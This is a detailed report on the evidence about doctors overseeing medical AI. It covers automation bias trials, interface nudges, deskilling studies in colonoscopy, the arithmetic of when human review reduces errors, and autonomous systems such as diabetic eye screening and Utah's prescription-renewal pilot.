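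The trial also had no group without AI, which is a more important limitation for judging AI overall. It compared faulty advice with good advice, so it cannot show whether doctors given faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the help that good advice provided. Other research suggests that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

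In the trial, 20 hours of training and complete freedom to ignore the AI did not fully protect the doctors from its errors. This does not show that training is useless, because every doctor in the trial was trained. The trial's figures also can't be used as the share of errors doctors would miss in a real clinic. Half of the recommendations in the second group were faulty, which might have made an alert doctor suspicious, and a real tool would give her fewer such clues.

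Some results point the other way. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in which incorrect AI help did not mislead primary care providers diagnosing skin disease, though people without medical expertise deferred to it. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot and those of physicians whose patients had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the physicians would have caught a mistake, because the researchers did not plant errors.

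### A traffic light beside the answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports a second randomised trial. It tested a nudge, meaning a change to the screen that steers people's attention without removing any of their choices. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Both groups had the same recommendations, but only one had the nudge.

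The nudge had two parts. The top of the panel showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test sets, to remind them that it makes mistakes. Next to each recommendation was a numeric rating and a coloured light. According to the trial's record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which has the same title as the preprint, three models from different companies (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light's colour. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the ratings were 95%, 80% and 70%, the average would be about 82% and the light would be red.

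The physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a promising result because the measure is cheap and leaves the decision with the physician. It also gives her something that most explanations do not, which is an opinion from outside the model that produced the advice. (It was not entirely from outside, since GPT-5.1 was among the three raters.)

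The interval is wide, however, and the true benefit could be very small. The physicians saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so their separate effects are unknown. The score also covers all six vignettes, so a higher score could reflect catching more bad advice, making better use of good advice, or both. The 7.6 points can't be compared with the 14-point gap to estimate how much of that gap the nudge would close, because the two trials used different models and comparisons.

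The planted errors may also have been too easy for the raters. A person inserted them, so the three models had no reason to share them. Real errors may be shared, because models that learn from similar text can make similar mistakes. The light would then be green or orange beside a wrong answer, which might discourage the physician from checking. A trial with the model's own errors would test this.

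### Deciding before seeing the answer

A simpler idea is to have the clinician commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which it reduced over-reliance on AI. There is less evidence for it in medicine than one might expect.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own answers with physicians who answered first. Seventy US physicians worked through vignettes with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs and list where they disagreed. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, who scored 75%.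 On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better than those who answered first, by 8.9 points.

This result is evidence against deciding first as a way to raise scores. It is much weaker evidence about catching errors, because the researchers planted none. The AI alone also scored higher on average than either group, so physicians who took in its analysis early were mostly getting good advice. With a worse model, deciding first might be the better order. Even in this study, when physicians who had decided first then consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases.

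Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's answers were partly influenced by the physicians'. Physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of those cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down her answer and keep it out of the prompt.

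People can still abandon an answer after committing to it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then see an AI's answer with passages from its sources and revise their own if they wished. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times. Every physician answered first, so the study does not show whether more of them would have gone wrong if they hadn't.

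The method does let a hospital count how often the AI changed a doctor's mind, and in which direction, because the doctor's first answer is on record. The World Medical Association calls for tracking AI recommendations against final decisions. That tracking would be much more informative if hospitals also recorded what the doctor thought before seeing the AI output.

### Explanations and citations

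In its principles, WHO asks for explanations that suit the people who receive them. Seeing an AI's reasoning might help a doctor spot flaws in it, and Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. Some had no AI, while others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the output.

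Step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, while the other formats made no significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. Those who saw a bare diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning did not appear to help them reject mistakes. Much of the benefit seems to have come from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more often, and from the model being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis).

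The list of five did worst. Radiologists gave the same answer as its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. The researchers suggest that a list of named options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. This is surprising because doctors use such lists themselves to avoid jumping to conclusions. The formats are hard to compare, though, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each one, and some radiologists might have made the same mistake without help.

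Earlier work also gave little support for explanations as a safeguard. In a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not prevent this. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports accuracy of 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the MIT study, clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation.

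Citations seem more useful than explanations because the doctor can read the source herself, but she may misjudge whether it supports the AI's answer. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions where they judged that none of the AI's sources supported the wrong answer. They did so in only 8 of 23 decisions where they judged that at least one source supported it.

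The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have judged its sources more generously, in which case the citations did not change their minds. The finding still casts doubt on the assumption that a doctor will verify an answer because it has a link beside it.

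*Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This may explain part of the mixed record. A radiologist can check an explanation that points to a shadow on a scan by looking at the shadow, but checking a paragraph that argues for a rare disease may take as long as making the diagnosis.

### Which designs have evidence behind them

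Of these measures, only the traffic light has improved physicians' scores in a randomised trial with deliberately wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning and the system that Everett and colleagues built raised overall accuracy, but neither trial established that physicians became better at rejecting errors. All three trials used vignettes. So does most of the randomised evidence on AI-assisted diagnosis, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Vignettes give physicians the relevant facts, which a real patient may not mention.

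Other common recommendations are supported mainly by their plausibility. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) proposes that systems show confidence levels and explanations, and that clinicians explicitly confirm an AI recommendation before it enters the medical record. Requiring confirmation might make doctors think about the recommendation, or they might confirm it out of habit. The ratings in the nudge trial came mostly from other models, so its results may not apply to a model's confidence in its own answer. The data-labelling experiment suggests that correcting a draft should be as easy as accepting it, but that experiment did not involve clinicians.

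A hospital could test how well its own staff catch errors without waiting for better trials. In a training session, it could plant a few known errors among the drafts, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation, and count how many the doctors send uncorrected. Repeating the exercise with a new screen design would show whether the design helps, without putting patients at risk.

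## Keeping the skills that checking requires

Doctors may catch a smaller share of AI errors over time as they do less of the work themselves. WHO describes a long-term risk that clinicians will lose competence as they hand routine duties to computers. Physicians may then lack the confidence to overrule an algorithm, and may be unable to carry out some tasks if a network failure or security breach makes the software unavailable.

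Oversight can fail long before a doctor loses the ability to work alone. After five years of AI drafts, the doctor in the patient messages example might still suspect that the advice about the tablets is wrong, but not be sure enough to delete it. Nobody would notice, because a draft she accepts despite her doubts looks the same as one she agrees with. It would be more obvious if she couldn't write a reply herself when the network went down.

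WHO also worries about "moral de-skilling". Physicians who ask chatbots about decisions with competing ethical considerations, such as whether to continue a burdensome treatment, may in time become unable to make hard judgements themselves. WHO offers no measurement of this effect, which would be difficult to measure because these decisions often have no agreed right answer. A chatbot could also improve a doctor's judgement by raising something she had overlooked. The worry is more persuasive if she asks for a verdict than if she asks for arguments on both sides.

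### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and learning it wrongly

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* sets out three risks to clinicians' independent ability, a distinction it credits to Berzin and Topol:

- Deskilling: a clinician loses an ability she once had.
- Never-skilling: a clinician never acquires the ability, because AI does the work through which she would have learned it.
- Mis-skilling: a clinician takes in the AI's errors or biases and makes them part of her own practice.

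Never-skilling mainly concerns trainees, but it can also affect experienced doctors in areas they don't know well. A cardiologist may know little more about a rare infection than a trainee does, and if she always asks an AI about such cases, she may never learn to recognise them.

Researchers need a different kind of study for each risk. They can detect deskilling by testing the same clinicians before and after they start using AI. Trainees have no earlier skill to measure, so a study of never-skilling has to compare the unaided performance of people who trained with AI and people who trained without it. To detect mis-skilling, researchers need to check whether a clinician repeats the AI's mistake on a later case without the AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites clinicians who abandon a correct judgement after wrong AI advice as evidence of mis-skilling, but that shows only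 a bad decision in one case, and the same clinicians might get the next case right.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

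Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the software switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give staff time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

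The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This is a large fall for such experienced people, but the study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so another change that winter could have caused the fall.

Workload is one possible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The increase doesn't prove that the endoscopists were busier, because they had stopped doing the screening work. The study has no record of how long they spent examining each bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

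The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and men have more adenomas than women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a significant fall in adenoma detection. They could not adjust for every difference, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of the patients.

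Chance may also have contributed. A centre that has an unusually good few months will probably do less well in the next few, regardless of the software it uses (regression to the mean). Detection fell by 12.1 points at the centre that started highest and by less than one point at the centre that started lowest.

The 25.3% detection rate in colonoscopies done with AI in the second period is also puzzling. It was no better than the endoscopists had managed alone before the software arrived, although such software raises detection by about 8 points in randomised trials. If the endoscopists had merely lost some unaided skill, the software should have made up for much of the loss. Perhaps they had become less careful in general, or perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit because exposure to AI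 had already lowered detection in the trials' unaided groups.

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue against a general drift over time on the grounds that such experienced endoscopists' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, AI probably did not erode those skills that quickly either. Their explanation is that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and focused without it. An endoscopist whose attention has slipped might recover it within days, but one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like needs retraining.

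### Later studies of colonoscopy

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
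|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the endoscopists in the Polish study were still using AI on other days, while those in their own study had stopped. Any harm may therefore be temporary.

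The Norwegian result is reassuring but far from decisive. The uncertainty around the experienced group's result still allows a fall of roughly five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also made no significant difference to this group while it was switched on, so they may have taken too little notice of it to lose skill. The inexperienced endoscopists were still learning throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

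A Japanese hospital offers a closer comparison with Poland because it performed colonoscopies with and without AI side by side. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it over three years, after matching the patients. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. However, ordinary learning over the three years could again have masked some loss of skill.

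Together, these studies make lasting harm from a few months of AI use seem less likely than the Polish figures alone suggested. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own study hypothesis-generating when they replied to letters about it.

### Other specialties and trainees

There is much less evidence outside colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, an international survey of specialists in lung procedures, asked how they perceived the risk but did not test their performance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, reports no direct evidence of deskilling among them. *Augmentation or erosion?* bases its finding about lost skill on the Polish study alone and classes that finding as a signal that needs confirmation. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring,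 because the loss that WHO fears would take years to appear and few clinicians have used language models for that long.

Trials with trainees mostly show that AI helps them learn. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who practised with diagnostic software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds on a training model, some of them with AI showing the path an expert would take. The guided trainees still did better in three later tests without the guidance.

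In these trials, trainees learned from AI but still had to do the task themselves. Never-skilling is a concern when AI does the task for them. A resident who compares her own reading of a scan with the software's is practising, but she may not be if she signs the software's report. The trials were also too short to show how five years of signing such reports would affect a doctor's skills.

Adding human teaching to AI study seems to help trainees learn. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* reports a randomised trial with 45 first-year residents. One group studied with textbooks and medical websites, another with ChatGPT, and a third with ChatGPT and a weekly hour in which a physician assessed and corrected ChatGPT's answers. The third group did best. It spent no more time than the others, because the hour with the physician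 replaced an hour of private study. Correcting the AI in front of trainees could also plausibly guard against mis-skilling, because it shows them where the AI is wrong.

### What WHO and the World Medical Association recommend

The World Medical Association says that physicians must maintain their core clinical expertise, and that handing tasks to AI must not erode the skills they need for safety-critical care or for working when AI is unavailable or unreliable. It asks health-care organisations to provide continuing education, simulation-based refresher sessions, periodic practice, and documented procedures for switching to manual work when AI fails. It also wants AI literacy taught in every medical degree and in mandatory professional development.

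WHO's recommendations concern knowledge of AI. It wants clinicians trained in five topics:

- how LMMs reach their outputs, and how far anyone can understand this
- how to recognise when a use of an LMM may be inappropriate
- how to avoid automation bias
- how to talk with and educate patients who use LMMs or are thinking of doing so
- the cybersecurity risks of LMMs

WHO expects governments, universities and hospitals to arrange the training, because developers and providers lack the interest, resources or expertise to ensure that health professionals use an LMM properly. The five topics do not include practice in the clinical skill itself, so a radiologist could master all of them and still become worse at reading scans. Knowing about automation bias also does not fully protect against it, as the trial with doctors trained in AI in Pakistan showed.

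The World Medical Association's list comes closer to the problem. The colonoscopy studies did not test simulation refreshers or drills for AI failure, but they are relevant to periodic practice. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. The Polish endoscopists already had something like this, doing 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, but their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the decline, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

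Practice may help more if clinicians find out how well they did. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline in performance without AI. A combined figure could hide this, because good results with AI would offset the worsening results without it.

Working without AI may also harm patients. If the software does find more adenomas, some will be missed on days when endoscopists practise without it. Simulation avoids this risk, but endoscopists who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than they do in routine work, so a good score would not rule out the loss of attention that Budzyń and colleagues suspect.

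### Which skills can lapse

Medicine has always let old skills go, and doctors no longer need to be able to detect diabetes by tasting urine. Van de Sande and colleagues argue more carefully that a change in clinicians' skills need not be unsafe. They describe "skill reallocation", in which a reliable tool takes over part of a task and clinicians turn their attention to other parts. For example, an endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on making sure the camera sees the whole bowel lining. They consider such reallocation unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

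*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a similar change, "restructuring", in which physicians' main competence moves from memorising facts to validating AI output and fitting it to the patient. But validating an output often requires the same skill as producing it, as when a radiologist has to read a mammogram to check an AI's reading of it.

Clinicians can probably let a skill lapse safely if they do not need it to notice the AI's errors or to keep patients safe while the AI is down. Typing up consultations is one example, since a doctor can check an AI-drafted note without being a fast typist and can write a short note by hand during an outage. She still needs to be able to remember what the patient said, because she checks the draft against that memory.

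A doctor who can no longer work out a child's dose in her head can check it with a second calculator, but she still needs to know roughly what a normal dose is, or she will not notice one that is ten times too large. This rough sense may be more important to protect than mental arithmetic, and doctors probably acquire much of it from the routine cases they are most tempted to hand over to AI.

By this test, endoscopists still need to be able to find polyps by eye, especially where the software gives no signal. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current devices do not warn an endoscopist when she has left part of the bowel lining unexamined or withdrawn the camera too fast. They also worry about sessile serrated lesions, a type of polyp that AI has been less successful at helping endoscopists find.

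The case for letting a skill lapse is weakest for moral judgement, because no laboratory test or second device can show that a chatbot's advice about ending treatment was wrong for a particular patient.

Not every clinician has to keep every skill. In the tuberculosis screening example, a few expert readers could check a sample of the X-rays that the software passed as normal, even if the staff who run the sessions never learn to read them. A hospital can rely less on a few experts in emergencies, because someone on duty must be able to do the task before help arrives. For tasks that might one day pass to AI entirely, the hospital would still have to decide how many people should keep the skill and how often they should practise.

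## Whether AI should support clinicians or replace them

The rule that a clinician has the final say rests partly on the factual claim that decisions are better when a clinician can change the AI's output than when the output takes effect unchanged. Ethical arguments for human authority could support the rule even if this claim were false, but whether it is true matters to patients. Testing it requires comparing an AI whose outputs a clinician reviews with the same AI without review, rather than comparing doctors who use AI with doctors who don't.

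### When review reduces errors

A reviewer removes errors by correcting wrong outputs and adds errors by changing right ones. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the clinician corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Review removes e × c and adds (1 − e) × w, so it lowers the total when

e × c > (1 − e) × w

In the earlier example, a hospital's software got 80 of 1,000 cases wrong and the doctors corrected 60% of the errors. Suppose the doctors also change 3% of the correct outputs to wrong ones, and the hospital then buys a better product. All the figures are invented.

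| Per 1,000 cases | AI wrong in 8% | AI wrong in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 80 | 20 |
| Errors the doctors correct | 48 | 12 |
| Correct outputs the doctors spoil | 28 | 29 |
| Errors after review | 60 | 37 |

The same doctors, reviewing equally well, would reduce total errors with the first product but increase them with the second. Review reduces the total only when the software's error rate is above w ÷ (c + w), where c is the share of the software's errors that doctors correct and w is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. This threshold is about 4.8% here, but it rises if better software makes the doctors less watchful. If they corrected only 20% of errors, it would be 13%.

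The calculation counts all errors equally, although some do more harm than others. With the better product, the doctors correct 12 errors and introduce about 29, so review is still worthwhile if the average error they correct does more than about two and a half times as much harm as the average error they introduce. That could easily be the case if they stop a few dangerous doses and needlessly delay some harmless prescriptions.

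Cases also differ in difficulty. Suppose the better product can flag 200 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain, and 15 of its 20 errors are among them. If the doctors review only those 200, they correct 9 errors and spoil about 6 correct outputs, leaving about 17 errors. That is fewer than if they review every case (37) or none (20), provided the flags reliably mark the cases the software is likely to get wrong.

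A clinician may also know things that aren't in the record, such as that the patient came in leaning on her husband's arm. When an AI is tested on written case files, an output is scored as correct if it fits the file, so the test will understate the AI's error rate in practice. And when a decision depends on the patient's values, no output is correct until someone has asked her what she wants.

### Comparisons on written cases

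A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues gave the question some urgency. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, an insignificant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so the physicians who could consult it mostly failed to benefit from its better answers. Because GPT-4 is now several generations old, the trial is more useful as evidence about the physicians than as a measure of what AI can do.

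Radiologists did something similar in an experiment that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described in a keynote, summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. An AI model read chest X-rays better than 78% of the 227 radiologists on a standard measure of accuracy, but showing them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. Rajpurkar attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. Automation bias makes c too low, while automation neglect makes w too high. A hospital that trains its doctors to be more suspicious of AI may therefore reduce automation bias but worsen automation neglect.

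Later trials show better results for doctors working with AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI clearly raised physicians' scores, though not to the level of the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled the research on clinicians working with language models in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using AI did not consistently do better than the AI. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. They also found that the overall quality of documentation improved but factual error rates were about 26% to 36%, which suggests that careful reviewers would still find many errors to correct in AI-assisted notes.

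An analysis of 52 clinical studies, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely achieve what researchers call "full complementarity", where the team does better than either the clinician or the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, and the differences between junior doctors and consultant haematologists disappeared once they had all seen the model's suggestions. The AI may have raised the juniors to the consultants' level, or everyone may have been giving the AI's answer, in which case the consultants' review added little.

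These results depend on the tool's design as well as the people using it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the benefit depended on the format of the advice, so a clinician-AI team that does worse than the AI alone might do better if the advice were presented differently.

Doctors and AI can also be better at different parts of the same patient's record. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records written by physicians and by models for patients with acute poisoning. The Chinese model DeepSeek scored almost perfectly at listing the diseases to consider, but physicians were significantly better at stating the actual diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to include the right diagnosis in its list but not rank it first. For diagnosis, at least, having a doctor choose from the AI's list seems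 better than either working alone.

### What vignettes can hide

Vignettes supply relevant facts that a doctor would otherwise have to draw out, and some have appeared in journals that the model may have learned from. According to *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones. The same review cites a pooled analysis of 83 studies in which generative AI was correct 52.1% of the time and expert physicians did 15.8% better. That figure includes many older models, so it is a poor guide to current ones, but newer models can also score higher because they have already seen the test cases. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* pooled 30 studies with 4,762 cases and rated most of the studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the diagnoses were already known.

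Researchers have begun to answer this objection. According to *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, Brodeur and colleagues found that a model designed for step-by-step reasoning outperformed physicians on several tests, including some with real emergency department cases. Results from real cases are harder to dismiss than results from textbook ones, but a model that reads the notes of a real case still benefits from the staff's judgment about what to record, and nobody acts on its answer.

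### The evidence by type of task

The broadest survey, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. It sorts them by task, counting some more than once.

| Task | Studies | Positive | Neutral or mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 88 | 75 | 11 | 2 |
| Treatment decisions and planning | 26 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
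| Screening and triage | 20 | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| Administration and documentation | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 140 studies, 121 (86%) had positive results. Strong and colleagues warn against treating this figure as an estimate of how effective AI is when used with a clinician. A study could count as positive because diagnoses became more accurate, work went faster or staff liked the tool. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from 45 studies of AI decision support, which sometimes improved decisions and sometimes did not.

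Even if every study had positive results, they would not settle whether AI should support clinicians or replace them. In diagnosis, 67 of the 88 studies compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of those 67 also reported how the AI did alone. In the other 31, clinicians could do better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone, and the reported results would not show this. Strong and colleagues conclude that AI seems most useful for bounded steps, such as highlighting part of a scan or drafting text, with clinicians responsible for the final judgement. This conclusion fits what researchers have tried, but it is weak evidence that the clinicians' final judgement improved the results, because few of the studies removed it.

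The type of task also determines how errors are found. A radiologist's reading can often be compared with a biopsy, while a treatment plan may have several defensible versions. For administrative work, a person still checked and signed off the output in all 11 studies, and Strong and colleagues point out that this checking can become a hidden job of its own.

There is much less evidence about what happens to patients. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions, four measured clinical outcomes in real care, such as asthma attacks or deaths from sepsis. A more accurate diagnosis may not help a patient if the clinic has no treatment to offer or no appointments for a month.

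### Trials in working clinics

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomised more than 100,000 women either to this standard reading or to screening in which software scored each mammogram for risk. In the software group, one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

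*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 without it, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Finding more cancers is not clearly a benefit, because some of them might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported a more persuasive result for interval cancers, which women discover between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's test for AI screening being no worse than screening without it.

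In this trial, AI replaced the second reader for most women, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial is good evidence that a screening programme can safely use one radiologist instead of two to read low-risk images. It cannot show what would happen if the programme removed the remaining radiologist, and the results would probably have been different if she had read the images alone, without the software's marks.

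*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had a tool that checked their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, which they could ignore. The tool was built on one of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI took part in the study. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. There was no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

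Here the clinician decided first and the AI checked her work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. This design reduces the risk that a doctor will approve whatever the AI suggests, and it suits a clinic where somebody has to examine the patient anyway. The clinician still has to make every decision, though, so it would not help a district that has no clinician.

Jim Hotaling, a surgeon at University of Utah Health, described a case of a surgeon and an AI tool working together in Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The tool found a note deep in a young patient's record that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before the age of 40. Hotaling confirmed this with the patient, who was then treated for a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem. This is one anecdote from a supporter of the technology, but it shows how software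 can search a record that few surgeons would have time to read in full, while the surgeon checks what it finds.

### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system, then called IDx-DR, that photographs the eye and decides without a specialist whether the patient needs a referral. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that supported the decision, which tested the system on 900 people in ten primary care clinics. The system correctly identified 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and 90.7% of those without it.

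The task suits autonomous AI unusually well. The system is used to answer one question about one kind of image, it can flag photographs that are too poor to use, and an eye specialist examines everyone it refers. The risk is to the roughly 13% of people with disease whom it wrongly classifies as healthy. Most of them should have another chance to be diagnosed at their next screening, though some may lose sight before then.

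Those losses need to be weighed against the disease missed in people who are never examined. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomised 164 young people to an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. All of the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the second. A less accurate examination can find far more disease if more people complete it. If those completion rates applied to 100 people with disease, a specialist who never made a mistake would find 22 of them, and software with the accuracy of the 2018 trial would find 87. The two trials studied different age groups, so this is only an illustration.

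### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. State law normally reserves this task for licensed professionals, so Utah suspended enforcement of some of its rules for the pilot. The list of 192 drugs includes treatments for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

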